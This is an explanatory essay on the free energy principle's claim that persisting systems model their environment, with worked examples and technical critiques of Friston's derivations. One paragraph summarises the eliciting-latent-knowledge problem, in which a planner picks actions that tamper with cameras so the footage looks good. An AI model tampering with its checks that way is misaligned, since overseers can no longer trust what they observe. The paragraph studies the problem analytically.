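# The free energy principle's claim that self-maintaining systems embody models of their environment

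## The claim and the terms it uses

The free energy principle is a mathematical claim about systems that keep their form over time. Karl Friston, a British neuroscientist, and his colleagues hold that any such system behaves as if it inferred what lies outside it and acted on what it inferred, provided a statistical boundary separates it from its surroundings. The usual examples are bacteria and brains, but the mathematics doesn't require life or a nervous system, and the broadest versions of the claim cover much more.

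Friston first proposed the idea as a theory of the brain, in papers from 2005 and 2010. It follows a line of thought going back to Hermann von Helmholtz, the nineteenth-century physicist and physiologist, who described perception as unconscious inference. A pattern of light on the retina has many possible causes, and the visual system has to infer which one produced it. In Friston's version, the brain has expectations about the causes of its sensory input. It can reduce the mismatch between the expectations and the input by revising the expectations or by moving the body to change the input. Friston measured this mismatch with variational free energy, a quantity statisticians already used for approximate inference.

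*Life as we know it* (Friston, 2013) argues that any system that exists will appear to minimise free energy, provided that it has a Markov blanket (the statistical boundary) and that its long-run averages settle down. Such systems "will appear to model—and act on—their world", and so preserve their own structure. The argument does not depend on the system having a brain. It reverses an earlier argument about living things, which Friston conceded was somewhat tautological. That argument was roughly that an organism has to keep its sensory states within limits, and that a system that did not minimise free energy would wander through an ever wider range of states and cease to exist, so organisms minimise free energy. Friston supported the new version with what he called a heuristic proof, starting from the equations of motion. He thought its conditions were so easy to meet that lifelike behaviour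 was almost inevitable wherever things interact only over short distances.

### Probability, surprisal and belief

Most quantities in the theory vary continuously, so it describes their probabilities with a *probability density*. The chance that an adult is exactly 170 centimetres tall, to infinite precision, is zero, but heights near some values are more common than heights near others. The density measures how concentrated the probability is around each height, and the area under its curve between 169 and 171 centimetres is the chance of a height in that range.

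*Surprisal* is the negative natural logarithm of a probability (or of a density, in the continuous case), measured in nats. Heads on a fair coin has a surprisal of 0.693 nats, and a one-in-a-thousand event has a surprisal of about 6.9. The surprisal of a state depends only on how often the system is in that state, not on whether anyone feels surprised. Lying on dry land has high surprisal for a fish and low surprisal for a cat. A system that persists by returning to a limited set of states has a low average surprisal. Information theorists call the long-run average of surprisal *entropy*.

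The *Kullback-Leibler divergence* measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. It is the average, weighted by the first distribution, of the logarithm of the ratio of the first distribution's probability to the second's at each outcome. If a gambler believes a coin is fair but it lands heads four times in five, the divergence of the gambler's belief from the real odds is 0.223 nats. The divergence is never negative, and it would be zero if the belief matched the odds. Swapping the two distributions can change the value, and here the divergence of the real odds from the belief is 0.193 nats.

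A *generative model* is a joint probability distribution over hidden causes and the observations they produce. A clerk in a windowless office might know that it rains one day in four, and that a colleague carries an umbrella on nine rainy days out of ten and on one dry day out of ten. These figures determine the probability of every combination of weather and umbrella. For example, the probability of rain with an umbrella is 0.225. When the colleague walks in with an umbrella, the clerk can divide 0.225 by 0.3, the total probability of seeing an umbrella, to get a *posterior* of 0.75. The posterior is the probability of the hidden cause given the observation.

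With a handful of possibilities the division is easy. With many interacting causes the total in the denominator becomes too large a sum to work out, and *variational free energy* is the statistician's way round it. Write *o* for the observation, *x* for the hidden cause, *p* for the generative model and *q* for some approximate belief about the cause. Then

F = −ln *p*(*o*) + KL[*q*(*x*) ‖ *p*(*x* | *o*)]

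The first term is the surprisal of the observation, and the second is the divergence of the belief from the exact posterior. Since the divergence cannot be negative, free energy is never less than surprisal. This form cannot be used directly because it contains the posterior, which nobody could compute. But free energy also equals the average of −ln *p*(*x*, *o*) under the belief *q*, minus the entropy of *q*, which requires only the generative model and the belief. A process can therefore lower free energy, and so bring its belief closer to the posterior, without knowing the posterior beforehand.

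### A worked example

Food is either near an organism or far from it, with equal prior probability. A chemical sensor fires with probability 0.8 if the food is near and 0.2 if it is far. Now the sensor fires.

The overall probability of firing is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.5, so the surprisal is 0.693 nats. The exact posterior probability of near is 0.4 / 0.5, or 80 per cent, which leaves 20 per cent for far. If the organism's belief is still 50/50, it diverges from the posterior by 0.223 nats, the same figure as for the gambler and the loaded coin. Adding this to the surprisal gives a free energy of 0.916 nats. The other formula gives the same result, since the average of −ln 0.4 and −ln 0.1 is 1.609, and subtracting the belief's entropy of 0.693 leaves 0.916. Other beliefs would give a lower or higher free energy.

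| Belief (near/far) | Divergence from posterior | Free energy |
|---|---|---|
| 20/80 | 0.832 | 1.525 |
| 50/50 | 0.223 | 0.916 |
| 80/20 | 0 | 0.693 |
| 99/1 | 0.181 | 0.874 |

Free energy is lowest at the exact posterior, where it equals the surprisal, its lower bound. Overconfidence also raises free energy, as the last row shows.

Acting can change the surprisal itself, which changing the belief cannot do. Suppose the organism belongs to a kind that spends 90 per cent of its time near food. For that kind, the sensor fires 74 per cent of the time, so firing has a surprisal of 0.301 nats and silence has a surprisal of 1.347 nats. An organism that moves towards food makes the less surprising reading more likely and stays within the range of conditions in which its kind is usually found. Friston uses the term *active inference* for the combination of perception, which brings free energy closer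 to surprisal, and action, which keeps surprisal low.

An organism can encode a belief without doing arithmetic. A molecule can encode one if its concentration settles at one level after the sensor fires and at another when it stays silent, provided that somebody has a rule for matching concentrations to beliefs. Friston includes this condition when he explains his proof. He says that *if* one interprets the internal states as standing for a belief about external states, then their motion looks like a descent on free energy.

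### The boundary and the four kinds of state

The free energy principle defines "internal" and "external" using a *Markov blanket*, a set of variables that, once known, makes the variables on its two sides statistically independent. For example, a geneticist who knows both parents' versions of a gene learns nothing more about the child's version by testing the grandparents. The parents' genes form a blanket between the grandparents and the grandchild, who resemble each other only through the parents.

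Friston divides the blanket into *sensory states* and *active states*, which gives four groups of states in all. *External states* affect sensory states, which affect *internal states*, which affect active states, which act back on the external ones. Internal states do not influence sensory states directly, and external states do not influence active states directly. In the windowless office, the weather is external, whatever comes in through the door is sensory, the clerk's thoughts are internal, and the notes the clerk sends out are active. The clerk's thoughts do not directly affect whether the colleague carries an umbrella, and the weather does not directly affect the notes. In Friston's biological example, the cell, the contents are internal, the surface of the membrane is sensory, and the protein filaments that brace the membrane from beneath are active.

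A blanket also has to last. Friston says a candle flame has no blanket because gas flowing from its surface destroys any pattern of molecular interactions almost at once.

The remaining condition is a *steady state*, in which the probability of each of the system's states stays constant even though the system itself keeps changing. At the height of lunch in a café, customers come and go, but the chance that twelve of the twenty tables are taken is the same at half past twelve as at one o'clock. In 2013 Friston made the stronger assumption of *ergodicity*, which lets an observer work out these probabilities from a single long history. In the café example, the share of time that one café spends with twelve tables taken would equal the probability of finding twelve taken on a random visit.

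### Three readings of "model"

Friston's wording leaves room for claims of quite different strength.

One reading is that a persisting system *contains* a model, as a ship contains a chart. Some part of the system would then carry information about the environment in a form that a biologist could in principle locate or damage. *Hierarchical Recursive Organization and the Free Energy Principle*, an article connecting the principle with psychoanalysis, states that the structure of the organism encodes a model of its environment, which should predict the organism's inputs better and better over time. This reading is the natural one for that statement. Friston's description of internal states as encoding beliefs about hidden states also suggests it.

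The claim can also mean that the system itself *is* a model. In this sense, the whole system fits its surroundings, as the shape of a hull fits the water, and no part of it has to represent anything. Friston appeals here to the good regulator theorem, a result from cybernetics that he summarises as "every good regulator is a model of its environment".

The weakest reading is that an observer can describe the system *as if* it had a model. A planet moves as if it were solving Newton's equations, but astronomers don't take this to mean that the planet contains them. Friston mostly words the claim this way in his 2013 paper, writing that things "appear" to infer and that internal states behave "as if they know where they are" among the external ones.

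If the proof succeeds, it establishes the as-if reading directly, but showing that the system contains a model takes a further step. Under the interpretation Friston proposes, the internal states encode a belief about the external states. The generative model is a different thing, the density that describes which states the system and its surroundings tend to occupy together. An observer could write that density down, but the proof does not show that there is a copy of it inside the blanket. The as-if reading is easier to establish, but it may apply to so many things that it tells us little about any of them, an objection critics have made forcefully.

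### Why correlation seems too little

The sensor in the food example carries information about food whether or not anything uses it. The usual measure is *mutual information*, the average amount by which learning one variable reduces uncertainty about another. The uncertainty about food is 0.693 nats before the sensor reports and 0.500 nats afterwards, whichever report it gives, so the mutual information is 0.193 nats. This figure would be the same if the sensor were attached to a rock. Light from an object leaves faint traces on the walls of a room as well as reaching the camera, so treating mutual information as knowledge would mean attributing knowledge to nearly everything.

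In the essay series *The accumulation of knowledge*, Flint (2021) asks what it means at the level of physics for knowledge to accumulate in a region of the world. In one of the essays, *Knowledge is not just precipitation of action*, he compares go-karts. One kart uses a camera to estimate the shape of the coming bend and plans its turn. A cruder kart drives straight until it bumps into a wall, then corrects a little and carries on. If the crude kart is fitted with a variety of sensors and a hard drive that stores every reading, it has more mutual information with the track than the planning kart does, but it still bumps into walls because its steering doesn't use the stored readings. Flint concludes that it has less knowledge of the track than the planning kart, and he supports this with a test that swaps the track at the last moment.

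The problem with mutual information is worse when data are processed. A program that turned the recordings into a map of the circuit would make them more useful to a driver. But it would add no mutual information, because it uses no new observations, and it would probably lose some.

Flint also sees a problem with defining knowledge as whatever guides successful action. If a ship's crew draws an accurate map of a coastline and the ship sinks before anyone uses it, it seems odd to deny that the map was knowledge. One reader of the essay replied that, by the same reasoning, the recording kart's data would count as knowledge, since somebody could always retrieve the hard drive. This is a good reply, and it suggests that the question should specify what could use the information. A sailor could have steered by the map, but the kart's steering, as built, could not use the recordings.

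Knowledge also seems to require the possibility of error. A thick tree ring usually indicates a wet year, but a ring can also thicken in a dry year if a neighbouring tree falls and lets in more light. A forester who took that ring as a sign of rain would be mistaken, but the tree would not. This suggests a rough distinction between *mere coupling*, which is any correlation, and *genuine knowledge*, which is information that the system itself can use and that could have been mistaken.

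AI safety researchers need a contrast of this kind. *Eliciting latent knowledge* is the problem of getting a trained model to report what it knows, including facts that its developers cannot observe. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, a report from the Alignment Research Center, describe a model that predicts what cameras will show, and a planner that picks actions whose predicted footage looks good. Some of those actions would tamper with the cameras. The model then "knows" (their quotation marks) about the tampering, though the footage doesn't reveal it. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) defines a solution as a training strategy that produces a capable system which honestly reports its beliefs. An answer counts as honest if it is the most probable one given those beliefs, even when it is false. This definition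 presupposes a fact about what the system believes. Friedl and colleagues acknowledge that philosophers have no universally accepted theory of knowledge, and for their theorems they simply represent the system's beliefs as a causal model of the world. Engineers working with an actual network cannot stipulate its beliefs. To check the model's report, they first have to decide which of its internal states amount to knowing that the camera has been tampered with and which merely vary with the tampering.

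## The derivation from persistence to apparent inference

The free energy principle seems to derive a system's beliefs from physics. If it does, nobody has to stipulate what the system believes, and it is easier to decide which internal states count as knowledge. The derivation starts with equations for noisy motion, assumes that the system persists and has a Markov blanket, and concludes that its internal states appear to hold beliefs about external ones. Friston set out the argument in 2013. *A free energy principle for a particular physics* (Friston, 2019) and *Bayesian Mechanics for Stationary Processes* (Da Costa, Friston and colleagues, 2021) rebuild it on different assumptions. The early steps are much the same in all three works, but the later two change what they treat as holding the beliefs.

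The mathematics covers both sides of the blanket at once. Below, *z* is the full list of variables, made up of external states *e*, sensory states *s*, active states *a* and internal states *i*. The blanket, *b*, is *s* and *a* together.

### Noisy motion that settles down

A *random dynamical system* is a set of variables whose motion is partly regular and partly random:

d*z*/d*t* = *f*(*z*) + *ω*

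The left side is the rate at which the state changes. The *flow*, *f*(*z*), is the system's average velocity when it is in state *z*, and *ω* is the random fluctuations. For a bead on a spring in warm water, the flow comes from the spring pulling the bead back towards its resting position, and the fluctuations come from water molecules hitting it. Friston assumes that the fluctuations follow a bell curve and are independent from one instant to the next. Γ, half their covariance, measures their strength.

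Nobody can predict where one bead will go, but a physicist can work out how a large crowd of identical beads would spread, using the Fokker-Planck equation:

∂*p*/∂*t* = −∇·(*f p* − Γ∇*p*)

Here *p* is the probability density of the state, and ∇*p* gives the direction and steepness of its increase. The expression in brackets is the probability current. The flow carries probability with it (*f p*), while the fluctuations spread it from regions of high density to regions of low density (−Γ∇*p*). The symbol ∇· denotes the net current out of each point, so the density falls wherever more current leaves than enters. At steady state, inflow matches outflow everywhere. The beads then keep a bell-curve distribution around the resting place, although each bead continues to jiggle.

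Persistence enters the argument only as the condition that the probabilities stop changing. In 2013 Friston obtained this condition by assuming ergodicity, and he considered only processes that take seconds to hours, such as those inside a cell, not development or evolution. The 2019 monograph assumes that the system eventually settles into a steady state that does not depend on where it started. Da Costa and colleagues assume that the probability density is steady from the outset, and their system need not be ergodic or even random. An embryo would not meet any of these conditions over the course of its development, because its likely states change from week to week.

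### Splitting the flow

Once the density is steady, one can write the flow in terms of it:

*f*(*z*) = (Γ + *Q*) ∇ ln *p*(*z*)

The part with Γ climbs towards likelier states. *Q* is an antisymmetric matrix, which means that swapping its rows and columns reverses its sign, and the motion it produces is always at right angles to the slope of ln *p*. That motion is the solenoidal flow, and it circulates along lines of equal probability. Friston compares the two together to walking up a winding mountain path. The system never comes to rest at the top because the fluctuations keep knocking it back down. (If Γ and *Q* vary from place to place, the formula needs correction terms, which Da Costa and colleagues include.)

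This adds little to the physics, as the single bead shows. If the bead's position *z* has variance 1, then ln *p* is −*z*²/2 plus a constant, its slope is −*z*, and the formula gives a flow of −Γ*z*, which is just the pull of the spring. If the water is stirred so that the bead also circles its resting place, *Q* is no longer zero, but in a symmetrical trap the bell curve is unchanged.

Friston calls this formula "the key result upon which most of this monograph rests". Da Costa and colleagues prove that, for systems of this type, a density is steady if and only if the flow has this form. So any such system with a steady state tends to move towards its more likely states, whether or not it is alive or has a blanket. The bead is usually near its resting place because the spring pulls it there. An observer can use the equation to infer the pull from where the bead is usually found, but the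 probabilities themselves exert no force.

### Adding the blanket

In the 2013 version, the blanket restricts direct influences, as in the windowless office. The flow of the internal and active states does not depend directly on *e*, and the flow of the external and sensory states does not depend directly on *i*.

This creates a puzzle, which Friston describes as an apparent paradox. The flow of the internal states doesn't depend on the external states, yet the formula above equates it with the slope of a density that does. The solution is to average. Collect all the moments at which the system's own states (*s*, *a* and *i*) have some particular values. The external states differ from one of these moments to the next, but the internal flow is the same at all of them. Averaging over the external states therefore leaves the flow unchanged, and it replaces the density of everything with the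 density of the system's own states:

*fᵢ* = (Γᵢ + *Qᵢ*) ∇ᵢ ln *p*(*s*, *a*, *i*)

*fₐ* = (Γₐ + *Qₐ*) ∇ₐ ln *p*(*s*, *a*, *i*)

The subscripts mark the internal or active part of each quantity. The internal and active states drift towards values that are likely given the present state of the rest of the system. Since −ln *p* is surprisal, they also drift towards system states with lower surprisal, so the system looks as if it resists being scattered.

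Deriving these two equations requires dropping any solenoidal flow that links one group of states to another. Biehl, Pollock and Kanai (2021), in *A Technical Critique of Some Parts of the Free Energy Principle*, point out that the 2013 paper did this without saying so. Friston, Da Costa and Parr (2020), in *Some interesting observations on the free energy principle*, replied to an earlier draft of the critique. They agreed that early accounts had not made the condition explicit and proposed a looser one, which rules out solenoidal coupling between the internal and active states on one side and the external and sensory states on the other, but allows it within each pair. Their examples of permitted coupling are the rhythm generators in a nervous system that drive breathing, where internal and active states oscillate together, and an eardrum vibrating with the air around it.

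So far, the argument involves only a system whose own states tend to return to their usual combinations, and whose internal states do so without direct contact with the environment. It does not yet involve beliefs.

### The 2013 version: each internal state holds a belief

Friston brings in belief by adding a probability distribution over the external states, *q*(*e* | *i*), which the internal states specify. As with the molecule in the food example, this takes a rule for matching internal states to beliefs. Free energy is then

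*F*(*s*, *a*, *i*) = −ln *p*(*s*, *a*, *i*) + KL[*q*(*e* | *i*) ‖ *p*(*e* | *s*, *a*, *i*)]

This is the formula from the food example, with the system's own states in place of the observation. The posterior *p*(*e* | *s*, *a*, *i*) describes how the external states vary across all the moments when the system's own states have these values. The generative model is the steady-state density.

Friston's *free energy lemma* asserts that the internal and active states descend free energy in the same way that they descend surprisal:

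*fᵢ* = −(Γᵢ + *Qᵢ*) ∇ᵢ *F*

*fₐ* = −(Γₐ + *Qₐ*) ∇ₐ *F*

Both descriptions must give the same motion, so the gradient of the divergence must be zero. Friston infers that the divergence must be at its minimum and that the belief must equal the posterior. The internal states will then appear to have inferred the states outside the blanket. The active states also descend the free energy gradient. Since free energy is never less than surprisal, its long-run average is an upper bound on the entropy of the system's states, and action will appear to hold the system together.

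Biehl and colleagues divide the argument into six steps and offer counterexamples to the lemma and to the inference from a zero slope to a perfect belief. Even without the counterexamples, requiring the belief to match the posterior at every moment is severe, because the belief depends only on the internal state, while the posterior usually depends on the blanket. The internal state would have to register whatever the blanket indicates about the outside, and its random jitter could not disturb the belief at all. Biehl and colleagues observe that this requirement can easily be avoided by letting the belief depend on the blanket too and defining it as the posterior. The lemma is then trivially true, but the internal states no longer have to encode anything.

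### The 2019 to 2021 version: the typical internal state holds it

The later version drops the requirement on each momentary state. Each blanket state has a most likely internal state and a distribution of external states, and Friston takes the first to represent the second. The belief then equals the posterior by definition, so the divergence is zero and free energy equals surprisal. He concedes that one could read this as a mathematical "sleight of hand".

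Inference of this kind is exact by definition, but Friston and colleagues acknowledge that the definition doesn't specify how internal states encode beliefs. Doing so requires choosing a form for the belief, such as a bell curve whose centre depends on the internal state. If a belief of that form doesn't match the posterior, the inference is approximate. Friston and colleagues argue that the size of the mismatch doesn't matter as long as it is the same everywhere, since adding a constant to a function doesn't change its slopes. They also say that the mismatch isn't guaranteed to be constant.

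Da Costa and colleagues work out the case in which the whole steady-state density is Gaussian, the many-variable form of the bell curve. The average and the most likely value then coincide. Write *ē*(*b*) for the average external state given the blanket, and *ī*(*b*) for the average internal state. With one variable of each kind, measured from its mean, these averages are straight lines:

*ē*(*b*) = [cov(*e*, *b*) / var(*b*)] × *b*

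*ī*(*b*) = [cov(*i*, *b*) / var(*b*)] × *b*

The *synchronisation map*, σ, takes the average internal state for each blanket state *b* to the average external state for that blanket state: σ(*ī*(*b*)) = *ē*(*b*). It goes from an average internal state back to a blanket state that would produce it, then forward to the average external state. With one variable of each kind, this means multiplying by cov(*e*, *b*) / cov(*i*, *b*). With more variables, matrices replace the fractions.

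The map does not always exist. Friston had assumed it did, because every blanket state has one most likely internal state and one most likely external state. The exact condition, given by Da Costa and colleagues, is that any two blanket states with the same average internal state must also have the same average external state. For example, many slightly different patterns of light on the retina may lead to the same activity in the visual cortex. This meets the condition if the patterns come from the same scene, but not if they come from different scenes, because the same activity would then have to stand for both. A system with at least as many internal variables as blanket variables will almost always meet the condition if its couplings are random.

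The belief attached to an internal state *i* is a Gaussian centred on σ(*i*), with the same spread as the true posterior. Only its centre depends on the internal state. Free energy becomes

*F*(*b*, *i*) = KL[*qᵢ*(*e*) ‖ *p*(*e* | *b*)] − ln *p*(*b*, *i*)

and for any given blanket state the average internal state minimises it. At the average, the belief matches the posterior, so the divergence is zero. The average is also the likeliest internal value, so the surprisal is as low as that blanket state permits.

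A similar result holds for action. Given the sensory state, the average active and internal states together minimise free energy. Da Costa and colleagues interpret the steady state as the agent's preferences, and they relate the result to the controllers that engineers use to hold a temperature or speed near a set value. In one simulation, they started a system in an improbable sensory state. The active variable moved in the opposite direction to the sensory variable, as if it were correcting a disturbance. They attribute this pattern to solenoidal flow.

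"Minimise" here refers to averages at steady state, not to every step of the motion. In the simulations, free energy mostly fell as a system returned from an unusual state, since more likely states have lower free energy. It can rise for a while where solenoidal flow is strong, and in a system with no random fluctuations it can rise and fall indefinitely.

The versions also differ in how they define a blanket. Da Costa and colleagues require only that internal and external variables be statistically independent given the blanket. In one of their examples, the variables meet this condition even though they influence each other directly, which the 2013 version would not allow. Biehl and colleagues show that neither conditional independence nor a restriction on which variables influence each other implies the other.

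| | Friston, 2013 | Friston, 2019 | Da Costa and colleagues, 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persistence | The system is ergodic | The system settles into a steady state | The steady state is Gaussian from the outset |
| Blanket | Limits on direct influence | Limits on direct influence, plus independence given the blanket | Independence given the blanket |
| What carries the belief | The internal state at each moment | The most likely internal state, given the blanket | The average internal state, given the blanket |
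| Further requirement | A belief that depends only on the internal state and matches the posterior | A belief that equals the posterior by definition, or has an assumed Gaussian form | A synchronisation map |

### Three beads on springs

A simple example has three small beads in a warm fluid. A spring ties each bead to its own anchor, and two more springs join the beads in a chain, with *y* at one end, *b* in the middle and *x* at the other end. No spring joins *y* directly to *x*, so once the position of *b* is known, neither end bead gives any further information about the other. The middle bead is therefore the blanket, with *y* as the external state and *x* as the internal state.

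Measure each position from its own average, in units that give *b* a variance of 1. Suppose that

*y* = 0.8*b* + noise of variance 0.36

*x* = 0.5*b* + noise of variance 0.75

Ordinary springs can produce these numbers. The springs from *x* to its anchor and from *x* to *b* are equally stiff, so *x* settles, on average, half as far out as *b*. The spring from *y* to *b* is four times as stiff as the spring from *y* to its anchor. All three beads have a variance of 1.

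Given *b*, the average of *y* is 0.8*b* and the average of *x* is 0.5*b*. The synchronisation map is therefore multiplication by 0.8/0.5, or 1.6. When *b* is at 1, *x* averages 0.5, the map turns this into 0.8, and 0.8 is the average position of *y*. The same holds wherever *b* happens to be. The average position of *x* "encodes" a belief about *y*, and the belief is exactly right. (The middle bead pulls on both of its neighbours and they both pull on it, so it counts as neither sensory nor active in Friston's sense. The example covers the perception half of the argument only.)

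The position of *x* at a single moment is a different matter. The covariance of *x* and *y* is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4, and since both variances are 1, *x* accounts for 0.4², or 16 per cent, of the variance of *y*. The middle bead accounts for 0.8², or 64 per cent. Here is how well an observer would do at guessing where *y* is:

| Estimate of *y* | Mean squared error |
|---|---|
| 0.8*b*, the best estimate from the middle bead | 0.36 |
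| 0.4*x*, the best estimate from the position of *x* at that moment | 0.84 |
| 0, a guess that ignores both beads | 1.00 |
| 1.6*x*, the synchronisation map applied to the position of *x* at that moment | 2.28 |

The map works only for averages. Applying it to the momentary position of *x* gives a worse estimate than one made without looking at the beads, because multiplying by 1.6 magnifies the noise in *x* along with the signal.

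Friston and colleagues accept this about the theory in general. They write that the states that carry beliefs are not the internal states "at any given moment", and that the interpretation as inference emerges only on average. They consider this unremarkable, since neuroscientists routinely average a brain's responses to many presentations of the same stimulus. An experimenter could likewise average the positions of *x* over many moments at which *b* was at 1. The noise would largely cancel, and the result would be close to 0.5. But the experimenter would be doing the averaging, and the bead has only one position at a time. The experimenter would also need to know the position of *b* to select those moments, and so could multiply *b* by 0.8 and ignore *x*.

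Biehl and colleagues raise the same problem in general terms. The most likely internal state is a function of the blanket alone, so it is unclear why the internal states should be said to encode the belief when the blanket already contains everything in it. In the example, the average of *x* is just half the position of *b*. Less noise in the internal state would bring its momentary value closer to its average. If the noise in *x* had a variance of 0.0075 instead of 0.75, *x* at a single moment would account for about 62 per cent of the variance of *y*. A large population of neurons might have such low noise, but the derivation doesn't require it, and no internal state can predict the outside better than its blanket does.

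### A description in terms of inference

If every step held for every system that persists behind a blanket, an observer who knew a system's steady-state density could describe its typical internal state as the right belief about the outside, given the blanket. The same observer could describe its typical action as one that keeps the system among its usual states. An engineer could also write down a desired steady state, solve the equations of motion, and obtain a simulated system that approximately settles into it.

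The derivation would not show that the system carries out the inference. Friston and colleagues say the principle is not that self-organising systems minimise variational free energy, only that they can always be read as approximating approximate Bayesian inference. *The free energy principle made simpler but not too simple* (2022) compares it to Hamilton's principle of least action, which a physicist can use to calculate the path of a ball but not to learn how to throw one. The paper presents the free energy principle as a general description of "things", in a particular sense of the word, rather than a falsifiable theory of how they behave. *How do inner screens enable imaginative experience?* is similarly cautious, saying that anything that physically exists "looks as if it infers" the properties of its environment.

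In the bead example, the description leaves out that the belief depends partly on the springs that hold *y*. The number 1.6 is 0.8 divided by 0.5, and the 0.8 comes from those springs. If the spring between *y* and *b* is loosened until the average of *y* is only 0.4*b*, the springs on *x* are untouched and *x* responds to any given position of *b* as before. But the synchronisation map is now 0.8, so an average position of 0.5 stands for *y* at 0.4 instead of 0.8. The belief has changed although nothing about *x* has. Two springs pull the bead towards a point halfway between its anchor and its neighbour, but no part of the bead multiplies by 1.6 or 0.8, or could use the result.

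A mechanism that computed a belief would need more, such as an internal variable holding an estimate of *y* and another process that used the estimate as input. Brains may well contain such mechanisms, but the derivation cannot show that they do, because it applies equally to systems without them.

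## Proofs and solvable systems that test the derivation

The derivation is meant to hold for every system of a certain type, so a single exception refutes a step. Critics have looked for exceptions among *linear* systems, in which the flow of each variable is a weighted sum of all the variables. The three beads on springs are one example. If a linear system has a steady state, that state is Gaussian and can be calculated from an exact formula, without simulation. These systems are far simpler than a cell, but Friston's argument is supposed to cover them.

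### Wiring does not guarantee independence

Friston's 2019 monograph claimed that a blanket in the wiring, with no direct influence between inside and outside, brings with it a blanket in the statistics, with inside and outside independent once the blanket is known. Biehl and colleagues disproved this with a system that has one variable of each kind:

d*e*/d*t* = −*e* − ⅔*s* − ⅔*a* + noise

d*s*/d*t* = −*s* − ⅔*e* − ⅔*a* + noise

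d*a*/d*t* = −*a* − ⅔*s* − ⅔*i* + noise

d*i*/d*t* = −*i* − ⅔*s* − ⅔*a* + noise

The wiring is correct, since *i* appears in neither of the first two equations and *e* in neither of the last two. In a Gaussian system, two variables are independent given all the others exactly when their entry in the inverse covariance matrix is zero. At this system's steady state, the entry for the external variable *e* and the internal variable *i* is −12/85, so the two have a correlation of about 0.15 among moments when *s* and *a* have the same values.

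The correlation arises because the sensory and active variables each affect both *e* and *i*, and neither *e* nor *i* responds instantly. Both therefore depend on recent values of *s* and *a*, which can't be fully determined from the present values.

A system can also have a perfect statistical blanket even when its internal and external variables are directly coupled. In a second system, most of the couplings are −½, and the direct coupling between internal and external variables is about −0.08. The exact value is a root of a fifth-degree equation. At that value, the direct coupling cancels the correlation that would otherwise remain between the internal and external variables given the blanket variables.

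Friston and colleagues agreed that neither condition implies the other. They replied that the principle applies only where both hold, and that early papers had failed to make this explicit. They dismissed the second example as fine-tuning. This position is consistent, but it undercuts Friston's earlier view that the conditions are easy to meet. If correct wiring isn't enough, someone has to show that many systems also have the required statistics.

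The reply offers a recipe for systems that have both. The recipe limits solenoidal flow and also makes active states independent of external states, and sensory states independent of internal states, in each case given everything else. The statistical links then form a chain from external to sensory to active to internal states. In the strictest version, which allows no solenoidal flow between different groups of states, the direct influences form the same chain. Biehl and colleagues had pointed out that sensory states then can't affect internal states directly, and active states can't affect external states directly. They doubted that the words "sensory" and "active" still fit. Friston and colleagues replied that the chain suits a simple cell, where the membrane's surface lies between the outside and the filaments beneath. Their looser version allows these direct effects, but only through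 solenoidal flow between the two groups in each pair.

### A lemma with no suitable belief

The 2013 free energy lemma needs a belief about the outside that depends only on the internal state. Biehl and colleagues found a system that meets both blanket conditions and for which no suitable belief exists. The sensory, active and internal variables jitter independently of one another, and the external variable follows the active one:

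d*e*/d*t* = −*e* + ½*a* + noise

Once *a* is known, the best estimate of *e* is *a*/4, so the centre of the posterior moves with *a*. The belief depends only on *i*, which is not connected to any other variable. Whatever belief an observer assigns to *i*, its divergence from the posterior will therefore change with *a*, but the lemma requires that divergence to stay constant.

Restoring the solenoidal terms that the 2013 paper dropped doesn't make the lemma hold. In another of their systems, the equation for the active variable requires the centre of the belief to fall by 10.6 for each unit rise in the internal variable, but the equation for the internal variable requires it to rise by about 0.12.

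Some systems do satisfy the lemma, and there the trouble is of another kind. Take four variables in a chain, in the order external, sensory, active, internal, with each neighbouring pair pushing on each other equally at strength ½. The exact posterior for *e* is a bell curve centred on *s*/2 with a variance of 1. Now assign the system a belief that never changes, a bell curve with the same variance and a fixed centre *μ*. The divergence is

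½(*μ* − *s*/2)²

This divergence contains neither *a* nor *i*, so adding it to the surprisal doesn't change the slopes that drive the active and internal variables, and the lemma still holds. But *μ* can be any number. If *μ* is 10, the divergence is 50 nats when *s* is at its most common value, 0. The system still moves exactly as the lemma requires, even though the belief attributed to it is very wrong and no evidence could change it.

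Friston and colleagues called this unremarkable because, in their view, only the slopes matter. But if so, the motion fits an absurd belief that never changes as well as it fits the exact posterior, so an observer can't infer the belief from the motion. The posterior has to be selected some other way, and the later version selects it by definition.

They also objected that the critique leaves out this later definition, although they granted that the 2013 paper had not specified it. Biehl and colleagues had already said that the newer principle is a different proposal and that their counterexamples to the lemma don't apply to it. Little dispute therefore remains about the 2013 lemma itself, which is false as stated.

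### What the internal states add

In the bead example, an observer who knew the position of the middle bead learned nothing more about the outside from the internal one. Biehl and colleagues base their general version of this objection on the *data processing inequality*, the theorem that processing a message cannot increase the information it carries about its source. The average internal state is derived from the blanket, so it can't carry more information about the outside than the blanket does, just as a photocopy of a letter can't reveal more about the writer than the letter does.

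The actual internal state is only a noisy estimate of that average. The internal bead's position accounts for just 25 per cent of the variance in the quantity that is supposed to encode its belief.

The reply's illustration has the same problem. Friston and colleagues treat a mercury thermometer as a system with all four kinds of state. The surrounding temperature is external, the mercury's temperature is sensory, its volume is active, and the height of the column is internal. If one knows the volume, also knowing the air temperature does not help predict the height, so the blanket holds. One can then describe the thermometer as either responding to forces or inferring the room's temperature. But the volume already determines the expected height, and the column serves as a temperature reading because people can easily see it.

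### How many systems qualify

Individual counterexamples leave open whether failures are rare. In *How particular is the physics of the free energy principle?*, Aguilera, Millidge and colleagues (2021) examined this question for a whole class of linear systems with weak couplings. In these systems, each variable returns to its resting value at the same rate, the noise is equally strong everywhere, and the variables affect each other only slightly. Weak coupling allows a calculation in stages, first with terms proportional to the couplings, then with products of two couplings, and so on.

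At the first stage, correct wiring does produce a statistical blanket. At the second stage a leftover link appears between inside and outside. For one variable of each kind, its size relative to the diagonal entries of the inverted covariance matrix is

−¼(*C*ₑₛ*C*ᵢₛ + *C*ₑₐ*C*ᵢₐ)

where *C*ₑₛ is the strength with which *s* pushes on *e*, and likewise for the others. Each product describes one blanket variable that drives both sides, which is the mechanism behind the −⅔ example. The link vanishes if the two products happen to cancel. It also vanishes at this stage if no blanket variable drives both sides, as in a one-way loop from external to sensory to internal to active and back to external. But further terms generally spoil the blanket in such loops once the couplings are stronger.

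With all four couplings at 0.1, the formula gives a link of 0.005, which an experimenter would probably never detect. Aguilera and colleagues accept that a blanket can be a fair approximation when couplings are very weak. The failure of exact independence is therefore a mild objection on its own for these systems.

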